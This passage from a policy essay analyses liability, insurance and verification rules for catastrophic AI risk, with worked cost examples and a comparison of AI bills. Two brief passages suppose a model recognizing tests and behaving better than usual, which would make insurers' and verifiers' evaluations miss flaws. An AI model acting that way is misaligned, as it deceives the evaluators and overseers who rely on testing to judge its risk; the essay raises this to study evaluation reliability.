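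Insurers also seem to have estimated the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, federal researchers examined actual incidents and found a rate closer to the insurers' figure.

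This is encouraging, but a high premium does not prove that insurers estimated the probability correctly, because, as Trout notes elsewhere, they also charge extra for uncertainty. The 1981 study also came out after the Three Mile Island accident, which may already have affected premiums.

Critics have long argued that the Act's cap on liability is a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap limits what operators owe without limiting the harm. The subsidy's value depends on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, which nobody knows. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion would be above the cap. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy would be worth about $84,000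 a year per reactor. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth about $8.4 million, more than five times the average site's premium.

One defense against this criticism is that few utilities could pay $16 billion by themselves. Without the Act, victims might collect less, even though the operator could in theory owe more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue, but that is a poor defense because any insurer makes money until the first large claim.

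### Insurance for AI companies

AI companies already carry several kinds of business insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions policies may cover losses when an agent writes faulty code or gives a client wrong information. General liability policies may cover injury or damage if an agent controls a physical product, and some cyber policies may provide coverage if an agent makes a data breach worse. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, even though few of those policies mention AI.

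Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The limits on what they do cover are far below the cost of a catastrophe.

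Specialist companies such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are trying to fill the gap. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. A company that passes an outside audit against the standard receives a certificate, which can help it get insurance. The standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents. Buyers who don't know whether to trust a new agent may value the certificate, but it does not give a frontier developer the means to pay for a catastrophe.

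Frontier developers appear to hold far less cover than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the paper the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only 15% of the $2 billion vaccine loss. Trout says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover because insurers are "balking" at multibillion-dollar lawsuits, and those suits concern much smaller harms than a catastrophe.

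Some large companies insure themselves through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft both have captives. A pure captive may formally satisfy an insurance requirement, but the parent's shareholders still bear the loss, and nobody outside the company examines the risk.

Lawmakers have required insurance for some risky technologies, including the antiterrorism products that the SAFETY Act protects. Since 2012, California law has also required it for one kind of AI, driverless cars. Before testing them on public roads, companies must show $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that they can insure themselves. The amount is small because one car can do limited damage. A frontier model can act in thousands of places at once, so a requirement of that size would be nearly useless.

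### Trout's proposals

Trout, now a research fellow at AIUC, has developed the most detailed plan for adapting the nuclear scheme to AI. AIUC could benefit from a larger insurance market, but Trout says AIUC did not fund the research, which was finished before Trout joined.

The 2024 version would make frontier developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive to developers, so victims could not sue cloud providers or users. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

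Private insurers alone could not meet a requirement to insure anything close to $200 billion. Trout's own 2025 paper estimates that the most coverage any company can buy commercially is below $20 billion. It also finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion judgment without insurance.

Private insurance runs out before it reaches losses that the richest developers couldn't pay themselves. The usual argument for requiring insurance, that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, therefore carries little weight for these developers. Insurance can still help with smaller developers, whose finances are closer to those of Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

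Trout's case for insuring the largest companies therefore rests mostly on other problems. These companies are racing for market share, and each would like its competitors to pay for safety research that benefits everyone. The company most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with its own money at risk can correct some of this by charging the company now for the risk of a catastrophe that its managers prefer not to think about.

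Much depends on the details of the requirement. In 2025 Trout compared two versions.

| | Likely to do little | Trout's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, including small ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for weapons or infrastructure failure | Allowed | Forbidden |
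| Pure captives | Allowed | Forbidden |

A small, broad insurance requirement would mostly rearrange existing policies. Insurers would compete on price, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims to show whether they had charged enough.

Insurers might not sell the preferred version. They told Trout that they would want a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that most would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

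Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear utilities did, and threatening them with a more expensive alternative if they refuse. Under that alternative, the government would make insurers sell cover jointly through a single pool. Either way, one insurer would probably cover the whole industry, so a developer could not switch to one that scrutinized it less.

Under negligence law, a single insurer might prefer not to raise the industry's safety standard, because courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. If the mutual pays for a new test that detects attacks on industrial controls, that test could become the standard, and any member that had not used it would be easier to sue. Trout expects insurance to work better under strict liability, because members would owe damages regardless of the industry's standard, and the mutual could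 save money only by preventing accidents.

AI developers would also find it harder to cooperate than nuclear utilities did. Most utilities served their own regions when they founded INPO, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. An engineer on loan to the mutual would see rivals' valuable secrets, and a member might use a safety complaint to delay a rival's model. Employing permanent staff who could not join a developer for several years after leaving would reduce the problem.

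In a Lawfare article, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a closer copy of the retrospective premiums. If a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest in proportion to how risky they were. With five equally risky developers, each of the other four would pay a quarter of the shortfall, compared with about 1% for each nuclear reactor. They would therefore have a much stronger reason to watch one another. But Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, and under such a formula, finding and fixing a dangerous fault would not reduce a developer's share.

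*Underwriting the Agent Economy* would copy Price-Anderson's layers for losses too large for the whole industry to bear, with the government paying only the amount beyond what private insurers and developers cover. In return, the government could demand better security and more disclosure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Such bonds could raise more than insurers will risk, but their buyers would need a clear definition of the disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A reactor accident happens at a known site, but a model's part in a cyberattack may never be discovered.

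*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government charge developers a fee for risks that nobody can insure privately, including human extinction. Experts, including the developers' own, would each estimate the risk and predict the others' estimates. They would earn more for an answer that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. Under certain assumptions, honesty is then the best strategy. However, the method does not reward accuracy, and developers with a shared interest in low fees could agree on their answers beforehand.

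### Whether insurers reward the truth

An insurer has more reason to want a truthful evaluation than an auditor paid by the developer it audits. If the evaluation misses a danger, the auditor may lose business, but an insurer that sold a $2 billion policy may have to pay $2 billion. The insurer can also refuse to sell cover until the developer runs a test, whereas a court can act on a missing test only after an accident.

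But an insurer may not find out for years that an evaluation understated a model's risk. Suppose an insurer relies on such an evaluation and sells $2 billion of cover for $20 million a year. If the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year, the insurer loses an average of $20 million a year. It still has a 90% chance of going five years without a claim, so the employee who accepted the evaluation will probably look successful for a long time.

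The insurer also has no reason to care about damage above its limit. Two equally likely faults cost it the same even if one could do $2 billion of harm and the other $2 trillion. Insurance therefore raises the amount of damage at which the judgment-proof problem begins, but doesn't remove the problem.

Trout thinks critics make too much of the lack of loss data. An insurer can pay testers to attack a copy of an AI model thousands of times, whereas nobody could melt down reactors to find out how often they fail. Such testing is a real advantage, although it could mislead the insurer if the model recognizes the tests and behaves better than usual.

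Insurers have a mixed record of pricing other catastrophic risks. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims came to only about a third of their premiums that year. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, ordinary commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe reasonably well once they have recognized it, but can fail badly with one they have not considered. An insurer's ability to price AI risk therefore depends partly on developers telling it about new dangers.

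Insurers may price cyber risk well across a whole market and still be unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are skeptical of AI insurance, expect premiums to depend mainly on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and industry. A developer could then lower its premium by releasing fewer models but not by testing them better.

Insurers can instead demand particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This works when the precaution is known to help and is easy to check. An AI insurer could list required tests, but a developer that passed them would have no reason to look for dangers not on the list. In the vaccine example, if the list mentioned only office networks, the developer would get a low premium and industrial controls would go untested.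 Cyber insurers have partly moved from yearly questionnaires to continuous scans of their customers' systems. An AI insurer would similarly need to change its tests as models changed, and keep some of the tests secret.

Insurers also punish lying more directly than many proposed AI laws would. An insurer can usually cancel a policy if the customer misstated something important when applying. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that it had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. A developer that hid three refrigeration shutdowns in 200 attempts could likewise lose its cover when the warehouse sued for $60 million.

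The threat of cancellation matters less to a developer that a large claim would bankrupt anyway, and cancelling the policy would leave the warehouse with nobody able to pay. A compulsory scheme could require the insurer to pay the victim before trying to recover the money from the developer. The insurer would bear the loss if the developer was insolvent, so it would have more reason to check the developer's answers before selling the policy.

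A duty to answer truthfully covers only what the developer knows. A developer that never tested industrial controls can truthfully say it knows of no fault in them. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model suggests that it may even prefer not to know, if a bad result would raise its premium. The insurer can prevent this by charging developers that skip the test as much as the riskiest ones, or by running the test itself.

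An insurer may also help a developer hide a bad result from others. Cyber insurers have sometimes provided the lawyers who suppress investigators' findings after a data breach. Trout recommends strict liability and mandatory disclosure as remedies. A duty to report serious findings to a regulator would stop a developer and its insurer from agreeing to keep them secret.

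## One release decision under each rule

A hypothetical release decision shows how a developer's incentive to test carefully differs under each rule. The developer is about to release a model that has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. A lenient test costs $1 million and finds the flaw 20% of the time. A rigorous test costs $5 million and finds it 90% of the time. Repairing the flaw costs $40 million. An unrepaired flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $5 billion of harm, and a repair cuts that chance to 1%. A model without the flaw causes no accident.

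These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of any real model's risk. They are based on the assumption that the developer repairs every flaw it finds.

### What each test costs society

| Step | Lenient test | Rigorous test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $1m | $5m |
| Chance of finding a flaw | 30% × 20% = 6% | 30% × 90% = 27% |
| Chance of missing a flaw | 30% × 80% = 24% | 30% × 10% = 3% |
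| Expected cost of repairs | 6% × $40m = $2.4m | 27% × $40m = $10.8m |
| Developer's own costs | $1m + $2.4m = $3.4m | $5m + $10.8m = $15.8m |
| Chance of an accident | 24% × 10% + 6% × 1% = 2.46% | 3% × 10% + 27% × 1% = 0.57% |
| Expected harm | 2.46% × $5,000m = $123.0m | 0.57% × $5,000m = $28.5m |
| Total cost to society | $126.4m | $44.3m |

The rigorous test prevents $94.5 million of expected harm and costs the developer an extra $12.4 million, leaving society $82.1 million better off. Repairs account for $8.4 million of the extra cost, so most of what the developer would save with a cheaper test comes from finding fewer flaws to fix.

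A developer will choose the rigorous test if it expects to pay for more than about 13% of the harm it causes, since $12.4 million is about 13% of $94.5 million. For example, it would choose that test under strict liability if one accident in four led to a successful claim.

### What the developer pays

| Rule | Lenient test | Rigorous test | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate gives full immunity | $3.4m | $15.8m | Lenient |
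| Strict liability, and the developer can pay in full | $126.4m | $44.3m | Rigorous |
| Fault only for flaws the developer knew about | $3.4m | $15.8m | Lenient |
| Skipping the rigorous test counts as fault | $123.4m | $15.8m | Rigorous |

Under full immunity, as in the original version of California's SB 813, the developer gets the same protection from either test. It pays only for the test and repairs, so it saves $12.4 million by choosing the lenient test. It would have no financial reason to repair a flaw it found unless the verifier insisted.

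Under strict liability, the developer bears the whole cost to society, so it chooses the rigorous test. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also let a state's attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the accident disrupted critical infrastructure. One $5 million penalty after an accident would add less than $100,000 to the developer's expected gain from choosing the rigorous test, so damages provide nearly all the incentive.

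If courts find fault only when a developer knew of a flaw, the developer will repair any flaw it finds, because releasing the model unrepaired would cost it an expected $500 million in damages. But it owes nothing for a flaw it missed, so it prefers the test that misses more, and it would do even better by not testing at all.

The incentive reverses if courts treat skipping the rigorous test as careless. The developer that ran the lenient test then pays for accidents from the flaws that test missed, which adds 24% × 10% × $5 billion, or $120 million, to its own $3.4 million. It owes nothing for the rare accidents that follow a repair, because a better test would not have prevented them. Victims still have to show that the rigorous test would have caught the flaw. If that test catches everything the lenient one does, it would have caught seven of every eight flaws the lenient test missed,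 which is enough to show that it more likely than not would have caught the one that harmed them.

The last two rules in the table differ in whether a court asks how good the test was. OpenAI said in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that GPT-4o passed "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". If courts accept a passed test as proof of care, developers will look for tests that are easy to pass.

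Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer already used. If one company ran the rigorous test, competitors that skipped it would then risk extra damages. However, the rule would also give competitors a reason to agree not to adopt expensive tests.

### Partial immunity and fines

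A certificate does less damage if courts sometimes disregard it. Suppose the developer normally has immunity, but a court lifts it with probability *q* when the lenient test missed the flaw behind an accident. The lenient test then costs the developer $3.4 million + *q* × $120 million, which exceeds the rigorous test's $15.8 million once *q* is above about 10%. If courts mistakenly lifted the immunity just as often when the rigorous test missed the flaw, that test would cost an extra *q* × $15 million, and the threshold would rise only to about 12%.

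*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* considers a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims as an alternative to immunity from claims over users' misuse. In this example, the presumption would still encourage rigorous testing if victims could overcome it a little more than 10% of the time after a weak test. Ohio's bill would probably not meet this condition, because ordinary carelessness is not on its list of acts that overcome the presumption.

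A regulator could instead require the rigorous test and fine developers that skip it. The expected fine would have to exceed $12.4 million. Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is too small even if the state always catches the developer. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would be large enough after 13 days. Neither text yet specifies a test as demanding as the one in the example.

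### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with assets of *A* million dollars, less than the $5 billion of harm, can lose no more than *A*. Under strict liability its expected costs are:

- lenient test: 3.4 + 0.0246*A*
- rigorous test: 15.8 + 0.0057*A*

The two are equal when *A* is 12.4 ÷ 0.0189, or about $656 million. A developer with between about $630 million and $656 million prefers the lenient test, and one with less prefers no test.

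Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer could not pay for a disaster, because the developer can avoid liability altogether by taking care. The example supports this, though the improvement is modest. If skipping the rigorous test counts as fault, the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars is 3.4 + 0.024*A* without the test and 15.8 with it, so the test is the less expensive choice when *A* is above about $517 million.

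Ramakrishnan's own illustration shows the limit of the argument. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Society does best if the developer spends $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer counts only the $5 billion it can lose, so its expected costs for the three options are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, and it spends $10 million.

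If courts required the $50 million program, the developer would comply, since $50 million is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability also gives it a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million program. But a developer thinking only of money would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, even if a court was certain to find it negligent.

Insurance could fill part of this gap. A fair premium for covering the whole $5 billion would be $123 million after a lenient test and $28.5 million after a rigorous one. A discount of $12.4 million would be enough, so the insurer would not have to judge the tests perfectly.

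Smaller policies leave much less room for a discount. With $2 billion of cover, the fair premiums differ by $37.8 million. With $500 million of cover, the most that Trout found many insurers willing to consider, they differ by about $9.5 million. At that level, even a perfectly informed insurer could not make rigor profitable for the developer unless the developer also had at least $156 million of its own at risk.

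Rarer but larger accidents make the problem much worse. If the accident is ten times less likely and does $50 billion of harm, each test has the same expected cost to society as before, but under strict liability the developer now needs about $6.6 billion in assets before it gains financially from choosing the more rigorous test. If the accident is a hundred times less likely and does $500 billion of harm, the developer needs about $66 billion.

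### What a verifier gains from a false pass

The verifier, too, can gain from a flattering result. Suppose a verifier's license is worth $100 million in future profit and this client is worth $20 million. The verifier runs the rigorous test and finds the flaw, but the developer does not want to spend $40 million on the repair and will leave if the verifier fails the model.

If the verifier passes the model anyway, it keeps the client but takes a 10% risk of losing its license after an accident. The expected loss is $10 million, so a verifier that cares only about money would pass the model. The chance of losing the license would have to exceed 20% to deter it.

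Rechecks can make up the difference. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers rechecked 20% of pollution readings. If a regulator rechecked 20% of models with the rigorous test, it would have an 18% chance of catching the flaw in this one. In the remaining 82% of cases, there would still be a 10% chance of an accident, which adds 8.2 percentage points. The verifier's total risk would be 26.2%, enough that a false pass would not be worth it.

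But if the chance of an accident is 1% instead of 10%, the same rechecks bring the total risk to only 18.8%, and the verifier again profits from a false pass. To deter the verifier, the regulator would need to recheck at least 21% of models instead of 12%. Without rechecks, the license would have to be worth more than $2 billion, compared with $200 million when the chance is 10%. Threatening to revoke a license after a catastrophe is therefore a weaker deterrent when the catastrophe is less likely.

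A verifier can favor its client at less risk by running only the lenient test, because it then has no bad result to hide. A rigorous recheck would have only a 21% chance of finding a flaw that the lenient test missed. If the verifier lost its license only when a flaw came to light, the regulator would have to recheck more than 90% of models to make the lenient test unprofitable. Inspecting the verifier's methods would cost the regulator much less. If a verifier lost its license simply for using a weak test, inspecting a little over 20% of assessments would be enough.

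The FRONTIER Act allows for both approaches but does not fix how often anyone will look.

### Combining a legal minimum with lawsuits

Shavell argues for combining regulation and liability because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay damages. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) also argue for combining them, because nobody knows beforehand how much care a court will demand. Their reason applies even to a rich company that victims always sue.

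In their model, extra care makes accidents less likely and improves a company's odds in court. A company that knows roughly where the legal standard lies tends to spend too much on care, because a little more may save it the entire cost of an accident. If the company has very little idea of the standard, it tends to spend too little, because the same extra care barely changes its odds in court. Companies also spend too little if further precautions are very expensive or if they expect courts to accept too little care. Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering as a technology with an uncertain standard. The standard for frontier AI is also uncertain, because experts have not agreed on which tests a careful developer should run.

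A legal minimum makes companies take more care, sometimes more than the minimum requires. Suppose there is also a medium test, which costs $2 million and finds the flaw half the time. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance a court would accept the lenient test, a 22% chance it would demand the medium one, and an 8% chance it would demand the rigorous one. A legislature then makes the medium test compulsory.

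| Test | Cost of test and repairs | Total expected cost before the law | Total expected cost after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $3.4m | $39.4m | Illegal |
| Medium | $8.0m | $14.0m | $28.0m |
| Rigorous | $15.8m | $15.8m | $15.8m |

Before the law, the developer chooses the medium test. The flaws this test misses cause $75 million of expected harm, and the developer expects to pay for 8% of it, because there is an 8% chance that a court demands the rigorous test. The law then requires at least the medium test, which the developer already runs. The developer now knows that no court will accept the lenient test. The relative odds of the medium and rigorous standards are still 22 to 8, so the chance that a court demands the rigorous test rises to about 27%. The developer now expects to pay $20 million in damages if it runs the medium test, so it switches to the rigorous one.

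For this reason Kolstad and colleagues conclude that, when a company would otherwise take too little care, the best legal minimum is usually lower than the level of care society wants. If the company already takes too much care, a minimum makes matters worse. In a comment on their paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) call the argument for combining liability with a legal minimum a conjecture and complete it by adding one mild assumption.

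The conclusion depends on how a new law changes what companies expect from courts. The developer might instead assume any court that would have accepted the lenient test will now accept the legal minimum. The chance that a court demands the rigorous test then stays at 8%, and the developer keeps running the medium test. American courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, which favors Kolstad and colleagues' assumption. Full immunity for compliance would remove the effect, since no court could require more than the minimum.

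Their model also assumes that regulators enforce the minimum perfectly and that companies can pay. A developer with only $100 million would keep running the medium test after the law took effect, at an expected cost of about $8.4 million, so the legislature would have to require the rigorous test directly.

Deaths are another reason to combine the two, because money cannot fully compensate the victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* studies cases in which potential victims can also reduce their exposure to danger. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is partial, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

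### Other assumptions that matter

Developers are most tempted to choose a weak test when the flaw would be expensive to fix. A repair that delays a major release by several months could cost a developer far more than $40 million. If the repair cost $400 million, the rigorous test would be only slightly better for society, at $141.5 million against $148 million, but it would cost the developer an extra $88 million. Courts would then have to lift a certificate's immunity about 73% of the time, instead of 10%, for the rigorous test to save the developer money.

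The rigorous test might also be less reliable than its designers think. If the model recognizes the test and behaves well in half the cases where the test would have exposed a flaw, the test finds only 45% of flaws. Its total cost to society then rises from $44.3 million to about $99.7 million, still lower than the lenient test's. False alarms matter less, since wrongly flagging 10% of sound models would add $2.8 million in unnecessary repairs.

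The example leaves out customers, who may pay more for a safer model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs of its failures, so the developer can charge them more if it invests in safety. Competition among those businesses generally increases that investment. Even with full immunity, the developer in the example would choose the rigorous test if doing so brought in an extra $12.4 million from customers who could tell the difference. But customers have no such reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. In the same analysis, audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow its adoption.

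A product's safety also depends on other companies' work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the general-purpose developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. A rule that puts all testing duties on a hospital or bank could have this effect.

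The example also leaves out legal costs, the benefits of releasing the model, the value of one developer's discoveries to the others, and what happens after an accident. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous claim might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

### The AI rules side by side

Some of these rules could not apply together, because the FRONTIER Act is meant to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Most of the rules still allow ordinary lawsuits.

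| Rule | What triggers consequences | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Developer's reward for truthful testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Harm caused by carelessness | Developer | Developer, if it uses one | Evidence of care, but bad results help victims |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Breaking duties to publish, follow a framework or report incidents | Developer, in fines | Developer, if it uses one | Small, because a weak test can comply |
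| Illinois SB 3444 (failed) | Intentional or reckless harm, or failure to meet the publishing conditions | Victims, if the developer is immune | Developer, if it uses one | Almost none, because a weak test earns the same immunity |
| California SB 813 (March 2025) | Harm without a valid certificate, or intentional harm | Victims, if the developer has a certificate | Developer, among designated verifiers | Almost none, because any certificate gives the same defense |
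| California SB 813 (as signed) | Harm caused by carelessness | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | A thorough audit is better evidence in court |
| Ohio H.B. 628 (proposed) | Harm caused by a listed act, such as misleading the verifier | Developer if victims prove the act, otherwise victims | Developer, among licensed verifiers | Disclosing known risks preserves its protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Breaking the framework or audit duties, or misleading the public | Developer, in fines | Developer, among independent auditors | Avoids fines, and the audit may help in court |
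| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Breaking disclosure or verification duties, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, in fines and suspended models; verifier, through its license | Developer, among licensed verifiers | A good report helps in court and avoids emergency orders |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury or other covered harm from a defective product | Developer, and sometimes its importer or the company using its model | Developer, if it uses one | Repairs prevent claims, but missing records can make claims harder to prove |
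| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophic harm | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model | Developer, if it uses one | Large, up to what the developer can pay |
| Trout's insurance proposal | A catastrophe named in the policy | Insurer up to the limit, and developers through premiums | Insurer, as a condition of cover | A lower premium, if the insurer can judge the tests |
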